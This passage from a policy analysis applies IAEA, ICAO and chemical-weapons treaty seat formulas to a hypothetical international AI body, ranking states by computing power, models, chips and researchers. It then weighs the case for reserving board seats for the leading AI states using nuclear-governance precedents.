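In May 2026 the American company OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policies on dangerous uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. China's membership was meant to keep the two largest AI powers talking. Scher and colleagues want to start with a similar group of states, but they would give the United States and China equal places on the Council instead of having the United States lead.

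The report does not describe any seats or votes. "Led by the United States" could mean that the United States would host the body, choose its head, write the first draft of its rules or have more votes than any other country. China could perhaps accept the United States hosting the body or writing the first draft, as many countries have done in organizations with headquarters in New York or Washington. It would be much less likely to accept permanently fewer votes than its main rival, especially now that it has an organization of its own. At Chicago in 1944, the United States asked for two votes on the ICAO Council and had to settle for one.

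## Who would qualify: applying the formulas to AI

Proposals to reserve seats for the leading AI states rarely include a way to identify them. This section applies the existing formulas to AI using published statistics. The resulting rankings and seat allocations are illustrative, since no AI body with such seats exists, but they show which states would qualify under almost any test and which would qualify only if the test were defined in certain ways.

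### Six indicators

Computing power on a state's territory is the closest thing AI has to a count of reactors. Epoch AI, an American research organization, estimates it from customs records and figures on domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is lower because many of those chips are weaker models. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese press report on the same data.

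These estimates have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI got this range by tracing how chips leave legal supply chains and by estimating how many chips Chinese dealers resell. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Tracking individual sites doesn't solve the problem. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reported that Epoch AI was following more than 60 giant data centres in July 2026, three of them in China. All the tracked sites together had only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

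Ownership of computing power is even more lopsided. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. But the companies that own chips are often not the ones using them to build advanced AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI computing power does not go to OpenAI, Anthropic or the other top developers.

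A third indicator is the number of notable models a country's developers produce. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, and keeps adding to the list. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the chapter containing these counts, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year.

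The count also gives equal weight to a record-breaking system and a much-cited research model. Measuring quality instead would narrow the gap between the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Neither measure includes systems that companies keep private, and Stanford HAI found that the developers of the most capable models now disclose the least about them.

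Ranking states by chip production gives a different order. The Federal Reserve (2025) calculated that in late 2023, 52 per cent of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge chips was in Taiwan, 18 per cent in South Korea, 15 per cent in the United States and none in China. The figures are old, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun production in the United States. They also leave out design, and chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity.

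To compare countries' AI researchers, Stanford HAI uses a count of leading AI authors and inventors. The United States has about 220,500, followed by India with 50,500 and Germany with 48,500. The count omits China, although China publishes more AI research than any other country and produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Switzerland and Singapore rank highest per person.

Public testing capacity, meaning a government's own ability to examine AI models for dangerous capabilities, is the hardest of the six to measure. A state may have an AI safety institute that lacks the staff to test a frontier model, or that no developer would allow to test one.

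The table gives the main figures. A dash means that the publisher gives no separate figure for that state.

| State or territory | AI computing power since 2022 | Data centres, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Cutting-edge chip capacity, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 5,427 | 50 | 220,520 | 15% |
| China | about 10% | 449 | 30 | – | 0% |
| South Korea | – | – | 5 | 5,960 | 18% |
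| United Kingdom | – | 523 | 1 | 34,370 | – |
| Canada | – | 337 | 1 | 31,450 | – |
| France | – | 322 | 1 | 18,820 | – |
| Germany | – | 529 | – | 48,520 | – |
| Netherlands | – | 298 | – | 13,960 | – |
| Australia | – | 314 | – | 14,540 | – |
| Japan | – | 222 | – | 6,280 | – |
| India | – | 153 | – | 50,460 | – |
| Brazil | – | 197 | – | 11,100 | – |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | – | 52% |

The data centre column covers all kinds of data centres, and Stanford HAI warns that it ignores their size. Ranking countries by this column would put China fourth, behind Germany and the United Kingdom, which is implausible for AI.

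### A ranking under two sets of weights

The IAEA's members failed to agree in the 1990s on how to weight their nuclear indicators, and weighting AI indicators raises the same problem. The illustrative ranking uses four of the six AI indicators. It leaves out public testing because there are no comparable figures, and company-owned computing power because including it would only widen the lead of the United States and China.

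On each indicator, the first state gets 10 points, the second gets 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. Tied states share the points for the places they occupy. The scoring works as follows:

- **Computing power:** the United States and China come first and second on Epoch AI's shares, and the others follow in order of their data centres.
- **Models:** states rank by notable models in 2025, with Hong Kong's counted as China's.
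- **Chips:** states rank by how many of five stages they have a leading company or factory in. The stages are AI chip design, cutting-edge manufacture, the fast memory AI chips need, packaging and testing, and chipmaking machines. The United States has all five, South Korea two (manufacture and memory), and China (design), Japan and the Netherlands (machines) one each.
- **Researchers:** states rank by authors and inventors, with China assumed to be second.

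The developer weighting counts computing power and models three times each, and chips and researchers once each. The supplier weighting counts chips and researchers three times each, and computing power and models once each. Taiwan is left out for now.

| State | Computing power | Models | Chips | Researchers | Total, developer weights | Total, supplier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 (1st) | 80 (1st) |
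| China | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 70 (2nd) | 66 (2nd) |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 45 (3rd) | 31 (4th) |
| Canada | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 41 (4th) | 27 (7th) |
| France | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 37 (5th) | 23 (9th) |
| South Korea | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33 (6th) | 35 (3rd) |
| Germany | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 31 (7th) | 29 (6th) |
| Netherlands | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 18 (8th) | 30 (5th) |
| Australia | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 (9th) | 13 (11th) |
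| Japan | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 (10th) | 22 (10th) |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 (11th) | 24 (8th) |
| Russia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 (12th) | 2 (13th) |
| Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (13th) | 3 (12th) |

If ten states get seats, nine are the same under both sets of weights. The tenth seat goes to Australia under developer weights and to India under supplier weights. The weights matter more if there are only five seats, as in the IAEA's original rule for global leaders. The United States, China and the United Kingdom still qualify either way, but the other two seats go to Canada and France under developer weights and to South Korea and the Netherlands under supplier weights.

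The United States is first on every indicator, so it would come first under any weights. China would be second under both sets of weights even with no points for researchers. Further down, the order could easily change. Scoring by rank turns the small gap between France's 322 data centres and Australia's 314 into a full point, the same as the huge gap between American and Chinese computing power. Germany could fairly object to its zero for chips, since its companies make the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. The United Arab Emirates gets no points despite its heavy investment in AI data centres.

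### The IAEA's rule: fourteen designated states

Suppose an AI body copied Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, including its eight areas, and the outgoing board followed the ranking with developer weights.

1. The board names the ten most advanced states: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.
2. It checks which areas have none of the ten. These are Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia.
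3. It adds the most advanced state in each. India leads its area easily. Brazil has more data centres than Mexico (197 to 173), and Russia has more than Poland (251 to 144). No African state appears in any of the published figures, so the board would have to choose by impression. South Africa is a plausible choice.

This produces 14 designated members. With supplier weights, India replaces Australia in the top ten. That leaves South East Asia and the Pacific without a global leader, so Australia gets a seat as the leader of that area, and the 14 members stay the same. Under the IAEA's rule, Australia and India both get seats with either set of weights because each is the strongest state in its own area.

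The rule does not protect a state with stronger neighbours in the same way. Japan shares the Far East with China and South Korea, so if it fell to eleventh place, it would lose its seat while much weaker states in other regions kept theirs.

Thirteen of the 14 states are the ones that the IAEA's Board designated in 2025, and South Korea is the only addition. The overlap could mean that the same countries lead in most advanced technologies. But it is also a reason for some doubt about the indicators, since the numbers of data centres and researchers partly reflect a country's size and wealth. A real board could also ignore the ranking and let Italy or Switzerland take turns with the Netherlands, as states do at the IAEA, without having to justify the choice.

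### ICAO's rule: ten elected states

Under ICAO's rule, the plenary would first set the number of seats for leading states, say ten, and then elect members to fill them from the states that nominated themselves.

Candidates could cite the figures in the ranking to make their case, but the figures would have no formal role and governments would vote as they liked. With 185 voters casting ten votes each, as many as 19 candidates could reach the required majority of 93, and the ten with the most votes would then win. Brazil or the United Arab Emirates could therefore hope to beat the Netherlands. Developing countries have a large majority in any plenary with near-universal membership, so a contested election would probably favour India over Australia.

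Given ICAO's history, governments would more likely agree on ten candidates in advance. One possible list is Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Brazil, Russia and South Africa would then seek seats in the ballot for geographic representation, though Russia would face much the same electorate that has repeatedly kept it off the ICAO Council.

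### The chemical weapons rule: sixteen industry seats

Under a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, each of five regional groups would give a fixed number of seats to its members with the most significant AI industries, judged by published data.

In Asia, the four seats would go to China, India, Japan and South Korea under either set of weights. The group of Western European and other states, which includes Australia, Canada and the United States, has far more strong candidates than its five seats. With developer weights, the seats would go to Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. With supplier weights, the Netherlands would replace France. Australia would not get a seat under either set. Based on the data, Russia would get Eastern Europe's single seat if its neighbours agreed to nominate it.

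The other two regions have more seats than they have countries in the figures. Brazil and Mexico would take two of Latin America's three seats, but neither Stanford HAI's list of data centres nor its list of researchers includes a third country from the region. Africa has three seats, but no African state appears in the figures. Liu and Turobov profile Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa, so a group using their data could fill Africa's seats with those three. The Congo supplies cobalt and other minerals but builds no advanced AI, so seating it would raise the same question as the IAEA's old argument about whether mining uranium makes a country "advanced".

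The table compares the three illustrative boards, counting only the seats for leading states.

| State | IAEA's rule (14 seats) | ICAO's rule (10 seats) | Chemical weapons rule (16 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, China, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | With developer weights |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | With supplier weights |
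| Australia | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes, if its region agrees |
| South Africa | Yes, by impression | No | Probably |
| Mexico | No | No | Yes |
| One more Latin American and two more African states | No | No | Yes |

Eight states sit on all three boards. The choice of formula mainly affects regional powers and mid-sized Western countries. Regional powers do well under the IAEA and chemical weapons formulas but not under ICAO's. Mid-sized Western countries do best under the IAEA formula and worst under the chemical weapons one.

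### A leading state that most members oppose

If most members turned against the United States, ICAO's rule would let them remove it at the next election by leaving its name off a secret ballot. Under the chemical weapons rule, keeping its seat would depend first on the Western group, which is largely made up of American allies. China would be more exposed under this rule, because its regional group includes India and Japan, and a divided group sends the choice to all the members. The IAEA's rule offers the most protection, since a majority of the board would have to openly refuse to designate a state that everyone knows is among the ten most advanced.

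If the United States lost its seat on an AI body, the consequences would also differ from those of Russia's defeats at ICAO. International aviation works without Russia on the Council. But if the United States then left the AI body, the remaining members would have at most 28 per cent of the world's AI computing power on their territory, which is hardly enough for the body to regulate AI effectively.

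Excluding Russia from an AI board would matter much less, because it ranks twelfth or thirteenth and qualifies only as the leader of a weak area. Voters at ICAO could consider this difference, and presumably would. Under the IAEA's rule, Russia would get a seat because it has 251 data centres, even if every other country in Eastern Europe objected.

### A state that hosts foreign companies' data centres

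*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said that Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026. Yet it is not among the 15 countries in Stanford HAI's list for 2025. If Malaysia ranked third for computing power in the illustration, it would score 24 with developer weights and replace Japan in the top ten, mainly because foreign companies had chosen to put their data centres there. With supplier weights, it would score only 8 and have no seat.

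Liu and Turobov distinguish what a state's companies supply from what is produced on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through production on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves government control.

The country where a data centre stands, the owner's country and the country of the developer that rents it could therefore all claim it. Ownership is sometimes unclear. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, described a company called Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Anyone applying an ownership test would have to decide whether that hardware counts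 for Singapore, where the company is registered, or for China.

Which claim counts should depend on the board's purpose. If the body inspects data centres, it needs the host's cooperation, because inspectors must enter the host's territory. If it writes rules for developing advanced models, the developer's home state matters more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. A host that owns none of the chips on its territory has less of this leverage. It can seize or tax a data centre, but the owner can stop sending new chips, and old ones soon lose their value.

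A seat for hosts also depends on accurate records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If Malaysia's eligibility were judged on its own records, chips that had left the country could still count in its favour.

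### Taiwan

TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations.

If Taiwan could compete in the illustration, it would have two of the five chip stages, manufacture and packaging, and would tie with South Korea for second place on that indicator. It would score nothing on the others. It would come eleventh with developer weights, scoring 8.5 to Japan's 9, and eighth with supplier weights, scoring 25.5 and pushing Japan out of the top ten. Both results probably underrate Taiwan, because counting stages treats the factories that everyone depends on as equal to a stage with several competing suppliers.

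None of the three rules would give Taiwan a seat unless the AI body first admitted it as a member. China would oppose that, and might claim Taiwan's industry as its own. Counting that industry as China's would raise its share of cutting-edge chip capacity in the Federal Reserve's figures from zero to 52 per cent. A treaty could rule this out by counting only the industry in territory a government controls, though China might refuse to sign it.

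The World Trade Organization and the IAEA offer partial precedents for including Taiwan. The WTO admits separate customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002. The IAEA recognized Beijing as the government of China in 1971 but has continued to apply safeguards in Taiwan. An AI body could similarly inspect or consult Taiwan's chip industry without giving Taiwan a vote. This would solve a practical problem for inspectors, but Taiwan's chipmakers would have no say in the rules.

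### A state overtaken within one term

Designated members of the IAEA's Board serve one-year terms, compared with two years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and three at ICAO. Nuclear programmes change so slowly that annual designation has made little difference, but AI changes much faster. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow roughly 16-fold during one ICAO term.

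A state that stopped buying chips would therefore lose its position quickly. Stanford HAI found that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, such a state's share of the total would fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent after one year and about 0.3 per cent after three.

Models can change the order even faster, because most states in the ranking have so few. If India had produced two notable models in 2025, it would have ranked fourth on that indicator. Its total with developer weights would have risen from 8 to 29, lifting it from eleventh place to eighth and pushing Japan out of the top ten. Two releases seem too few to decide a seat on an international board. Averaging the figures over three years would make the list steadier, but it would delay a seat for a fast-rising state.

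Letting an overtaken state finish its term does little harm, since it has only one vote. Leaving a rising state off the board is more serious, because its companies must follow rules it had no part in making. A right to join discussions without a vote, like the one in ICAO's Article 53, would partly solve this. For an AI body, short terms combined with this right would probably work better than replacing members mid-term.

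The annual rule is also useful only with current data. A board choosing members in June 2026 would have had 2025 figures for models and researchers, but its chip capacity figures would have been nearly three years old.

### A first board with no predecessor

The IAEA's rule cannot be used to choose an AI body's first board, because it relies on the outgoing board to name the leading states, and a new body has no outgoing board. For the IAEA's first board, in 1957, a Preparatory Commission named the leading states and mostly chose its own members. The committee that drew up the ILO's first list of leading industrial states in 1919 chose them by reputation.

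For AI, the membership of such a commission might matter more than the wording of the rule. A commission based on the American-led body that OpenAI suggested would probably include most US allies, while one based on China's World AI Cooperation Organization would not include the United States unless it joined. The two could apply "most advanced" in good faith and still choose different states for the last few seats.

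ICAO's rule avoids the problem, because the plenary can elect the board at its first meeting. The chemical weapons rule mostly avoids it too, although the treaty has to fix each region's share before anyone votes. An AI body that preferred the IAEA's system could have the plenary elect the leading states for the first year and let the board designate them after that.

If a commission chose the first members, the number of elected seats would determine how long its choices lasted. The designated states had a majority on the IAEA's first Board, but if the AI body also copied the IAEA's present 22 elected seats, the elected members would outnumber the 14 designated states in the illustration. The elected members could then replace a badly chosen state after a year, if they could agree on which state was more advanced.

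## The case for reserving seats for frontier AI states, premise by premise

The argument for reserving seats on an AI body for the frontier AI states has five premises:

1. Rules on a technology fail unless the states that hold it take part.
2. Those states will take part only if they can count on a seat on the board.
3. The members can identify the leading states in a way that the others accept.
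4. A seat does not shield the state that holds it from oversight.
5. The states without such seats will accept the body anyway.

Premises 1 and 2 give the reason for having the seats, and the other three address the main worries about them. The case depends on all five. If premise 2 is false, for example, the seats are unnecessary, and if premise 4 is false, they may do harm.

### Premise 1: the rules need the leading states

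An AI body could not inspect data centres in a country that had not joined, and nearly three-quarters of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States. Inspectors may also need the leading states' help to find violations elsewhere. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by a former head of IAEA safeguards for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that finding a secret nuclear site usually takes intelligence capabilities the IAEA lacks.

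In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA Board satellite images of a trench running from a North Korean laboratory to an underground waste tank. This was the first time a state's intelligence had been presented to the Board, according to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake, but within days the Board unanimously backed the inspectors' request for access. Inspectors looking for a hidden data centre would need similar intelligence, and the United States and China are among the few countries that could provide it.

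The history of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) counts against the premise. The treaty took effect in 1970, but China and France, two of the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Most countries still complied. A rule against the spread of a technology can work even if some states that have the technology stay out, as long as most other countries agree not to acquire it and the main suppliers cooperate.

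A defender can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union were in the NPT from the start. An AI agreement without the United States or China would be more like the NPT without one of the superpowers. An AI agreement would also probably aim to limit what the most advanced developers do, not only to stop other countries from catching up. The premise is hard to deny for an agreement with that aim. It is much weaker for a body that writes technical standards or gives scientific advice, which could do useful work even if one of the two countries stayed out.

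However, a leading state's membership of an AI body would be worth little unless other members could check what it was doing. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The Convention had no inspectors.

### Premise 2: they will join only for a seat

The negotiations over the IAEA provide the best evidence for this premise. By late 1955 both superpowers wanted a secure place on the Board, and the Soviet Union had asked for a permanent one. Most of the twelve governments that met in Washington in 1956 agreed that some seats should not depend on election, and Mayhew found that some of those governments openly called these "permanent seats".

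But both superpowers settled for a one-year designation that the Board could renew. The United States accepted even less security at ICAO, where the Assembly can vote out any Council member at the next election. At both bodies, the United States could be confident of a seat without a legal right to one. The premise is therefore plausible only if "count on" means "reasonably expect".

A reserved seat has also failed to bring states in or keep them cooperating:

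- In 1919 the International Labour Organization reserved one of its first eight seats for the United States, which stayed out until 1934.
- The American plan for ICAO in 1944 gave the Soviet Union two Council seats, but the Soviet Union did not come to the conference and joined only in the 1970s.
- Russia had a veto on the commission overseeing its New START treaty with the United States, because the two sides decided by consensus. It still halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine.

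Some states have stayed in an organization after losing their seat on its governing body. South Africa remained in the IAEA after losing its Board seat in 1977, and Russia has remained in ICAO, the chemical weapons organization and the International Maritime Organization after its election defeats. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, but it had no reserved seat to lose. According to the Belfer Center, it left three days after the Board found that it was widening its violations and suspended most of its technical assistance. North Korea seems to have left more because of those decisions than because of who sat on the Board.

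These cases are weaker evidence about the United States and China. South Africa and Russia had more to lose by leaving than the organizations had to lose without them. An AI body would probably lose more without the United States than the United States would lose by leaving. The cases also involve states that had already joined, but the harder problem for an AI body may be getting the leading states to join at all.

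The Soviet Union gave a related warning at the IAEA in 1970, when it said that disturbing the "political balance" on the Board might discourage states from joining the NPT. The General Conference enlarged the Board over its objections, and the Soviet Union stayed in the agency. West Germany and Italy, which gained designated seats in 1973, ratified the NPT in 1975. The seats may have encouraged them to ratify, but both countries had also been waiting for a special safeguards arrangement for the European Community, so it is hard to know how much the seats mattered.

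A secure seat probably makes joining easier for a government that already has reasons to join. There isn't enough evidence to claim that the leading states will take part only if they get one.

### Premise 3: members can agree on who leads

The states in the top places can be identified fairly reliably. The United States and China rank first and second in AI under both sets of weights in the illustrative ranking, and eight states get seats under all three formulas applied to AI. IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of "most advanced", yet the Board has filled the designated seats every year since the agency began.

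Reserving only as many seats as there are undisputed leaders could avoid the disputes over the last places, but the International Labour Organization rejected this idea in 1922 after objections from states that would have narrowly missed out. An AI body could have the same trouble, because France, South Korea or India would have a vote on a rule that excluded it.

Another solution is to drop the test. In 1970 Lebanon and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed that the outgoing IAEA Board elect ten members each year: two from North America, two from Western Europe and one from each of the other six areas. Nobody would have had to decide which states were the most advanced. Mayhew records that no other delegation commented on the proposal when the Board next met.

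Applied to AI, this formula would seat the United States and Canada, since the IAEA's North American area has no other members. China would compete with Japan and South Korea for a single seat. China would very likely win it, and Japan and South Korea would then have to seek ordinary elected seats despite their importance in the chip industry. The formula avoids an argument about measurement by giving some areas many more seats than their share of the technology would justify.

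Members can also accept a list of designated states without accepting the reasoning behind it. That has mostly been enough at the IAEA, where a designated seat brings few extra duties. If an AI treaty attached inspections or higher payments to the seats, governments would look much more closely at how the board chose, and some might argue that they were less advanced than they seemed.

### Premise 4: a seat is not a shield

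The IAEA has the longest record on this question. By 2015 it had dealt with more cases of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, according to the Belfer Center. IAEA staff have reported eight states to the Board for breaches. The table lists the Board's decisions and the votes for, against and abstaining.

| Date | State | Board's decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
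| July 1991 | Iraq | Non-compliance, reported to the Security Council | 31–1–3 |
| June 1992 | Romania | Past non-compliance noted, reported for information only | No vote |
| April 1993 | North Korea | Non-compliance, reported to the Security Council | 28–2–4 |
| March 2004 | Libya | Past non-compliance, reported for information only | No vote |
| November 2004 | South Korea | "Serious concern", no finding and no report | No vote |
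| Early 2005 | Egypt | No finding and no report | No vote |
| September 2005 | Iran | Non-compliance, report postponed | 22–1–12 |
| February 2006 | Iran | Reported to the Security Council | 27–3–5 |
| June 2011 | Syria | Non-compliance, reported to the Security Council | 17–6–11 |
| June 2025 | Iran | Non-compliance, not yet reported | 19–3–11 |
| September 2026 | Iran | Reported to the Security Council | 23–3–8 |

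The Belfer Center gives the votes on Iraq and North Korea and the first two on Iran. The Saudi Gazette reports that in June 2025 Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven members abstained and two did not vote. That leaves 19 in favour. The 2026 figures come from Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The remaining member in 2026 could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*.

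Iran appears more than once partly because a finding of non-compliance does not automatically lead to a report. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under the standard safeguards agreement it "may". UNIDIR concludes that the Board has discretion in practice. After the 2025 finding, the Board waited fifteen months to report.

#### What the record can show

None of the eight states appears to have been a designated member when the Board considered its case. Iraq was on the Board in 1991 and cast the only vote against the resolution, but it almost certainly had an elected seat, since India was the designated member from its area. The closest to an exception is Egypt, which the Board designated in 1977 to replace South Africa. In 2005 the Director General reported that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, but the Board made no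 finding against it.

This evidence still gives some support to the case for reserved seats. Iraq's vote did not protect it. Russia and China are designated members, but only one other state joined them each time they voted against the resolutions on Iran in 2025 and 2026. A designated seat does not prevent inspections either. The Belfer Center noted in 2015 that Japan, which has held such a seat since 1957, was the only country inspected more often than Iran in recent years.

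But the absence of designated members from the list proves little, because the strictest rules do not apply to the most powerful of them. States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept *comprehensive* safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary-offer agreements, under which they choose the civilian facilities that inspectors may visit. India's safeguards cover only specified items. Six of the thirteen designated members in 2026 (China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are therefore not under comprehensive safeguards. India was a designated member when it exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The Board made no finding of non-compliance, because India had not joined the NPT and the IAEA did not safeguard the reactor that produced the plutonium.

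The other seven (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Africa) do have comprehensive safeguards, but cases are so rare that we would not expect any in a group this small. If eight of roughly 180 states have had a case, a random group of seven would include about 0.3 of those states on average (7 × 8 ÷ 180). The record would probably look the same whether or not designated seats protected their holders.

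#### Other kinds of protection

South Korea's case suggests that allies on the Board may matter more than a reserved seat. Its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in small amounts, and the government said it had not known. The United States had wanted the Board to report Iran quickly, but in November 2004 its ambassador argued that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of IAEA safeguards, later wrote that the Board's failure to make a finding set "an unfortunate precedent" and was partly political.

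Leading states can also influence the Board's decisions without winning a vote. In September 2005, the European sponsors of a resolution on Iran wanted to report Iran to the Security Council immediately. China and Russia objected, and the sponsors removed the immediate report from the resolution. Neither country voted against the final text.

The Security Council veto protects the leading powers much more than a Board seat does. Murphy points out that the Security Council is unlikely to take concrete action against Iran, because Russia and China can block it. The United States and China both have vetoes, so an AI body that reported either of them to the Security Council could expect no action. This supports the premise in a narrow sense, because a seat would add little to the protection they already have, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants the body to restrain them.

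The IAEA Statute lets a state vote on its own case, as Iraq did. An AI treaty could easily improve on this by copying ICAO's rule, which bars parties to a dispute from voting on it. More importantly, the treaty could require every state with a reserved seat to accept the same inspections as all other states.

That requirement would make premise 4 much stronger but weaken premise 2. A seat with one vote is little to offer a country in exchange for letting foreign inspectors into its most advanced data centres. The nuclear-weapon states got their Board seats without having to accept comprehensive inspections, so their willingness to join the IAEA does not show that the United States and China would accept inspections in exchange for a seat.

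### Premise 5: the other states will accept the body

The IAEA's membership is the best argument for this premise. Eighty-six states attended the 1956 conference on the Statute and 70 signed it, according to Mayhew, even though designated members would have a majority on the first Board. The agency now has 182 members, even though 147 of them are off the Board at any one time and twelve cannot stand for election because they are not assigned to any of the agency's geographic areas.

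Membership is only weak evidence of approval, though, because a government that dislikes the Board still has good reasons to stay in the agency. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology, and Wasil and colleagues think sharing benefits in this way could also draw states into an AI agreement. Also, a state with NPT safeguards cannot escape them by leaving the agency. After North Korea left in 1994, the IAEA continued to treat the country's safeguards agreement as binding.

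Acceptance also required a concession. When the NPT was about to bring many more countries under inspection, those countries pressed for a broader Board, and the amendment that followed ended the designated members' majority. This suggests that other states may tolerate reserved seats more easily if their representatives can outvote the states that hold them.

Formal acceptance does not guarantee cooperation in a crisis, because a state can remain a member while refusing the inspections that matter most. In September 2026 Iran's mission dismissed the Board's decision as a "political resolution" that lacked consensus. Murphy reports that Iran had not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Not all of this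 can fairly be blamed on the Board's composition, since Iran was also reacting to the bombing.

#### Equality and the people affected

Some objections would apply even if every state joined. Reserved seats are in tension with the principle of sovereign equality in the IAEA Statute. Equal votes among Board members do not remove the unfairness, because a state without a seat has no vote on the Board.

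Another objection rests on the principle, held by many political philosophers, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. AI can change work, public debate and security even in countries with no AI industry, and people there could reasonably ask why owning the technology should count for more than being affected by it.

This is a serious objection, but it does not support sovereign equality either. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. A board that represented everyone affected would give more weight to large populations. The United States and China would still do well, since together they have about a fifth of the world's people, but India would have at least as good a claim as China and a much better one than the United States.

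A defender can also reply that a body without the leading states would do little for the people affected, however fairly it chose its board. This is the best reply, but it depends on premise 2. If the United States and China would join without reserved seats, other countries would be giving up some equality for nothing. Even if reserved seats are necessary, the reply justifies only as many as are needed to get the leading states to join.

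Governments that dislike the terms also have more choice than in 1957, when the IAEA had no rival. If an American-led body reserved its best seats for US allies, many developing countries could put their effort into China's World AI Cooperation Organization instead.

### Where the analogy is weaker

Companies hold most AI capability, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and ran the early nuclear programmes. A seat for the United States would not give the board direct control over an American AI company. ICAO's approach partly addresses this problem, since private companies make most of the world's airliners and run many of its airlines. States agree on the rules and then apply them through their own laws and licences. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons goes further and sends inspectors into private plants. Governments could use both methods for AI.

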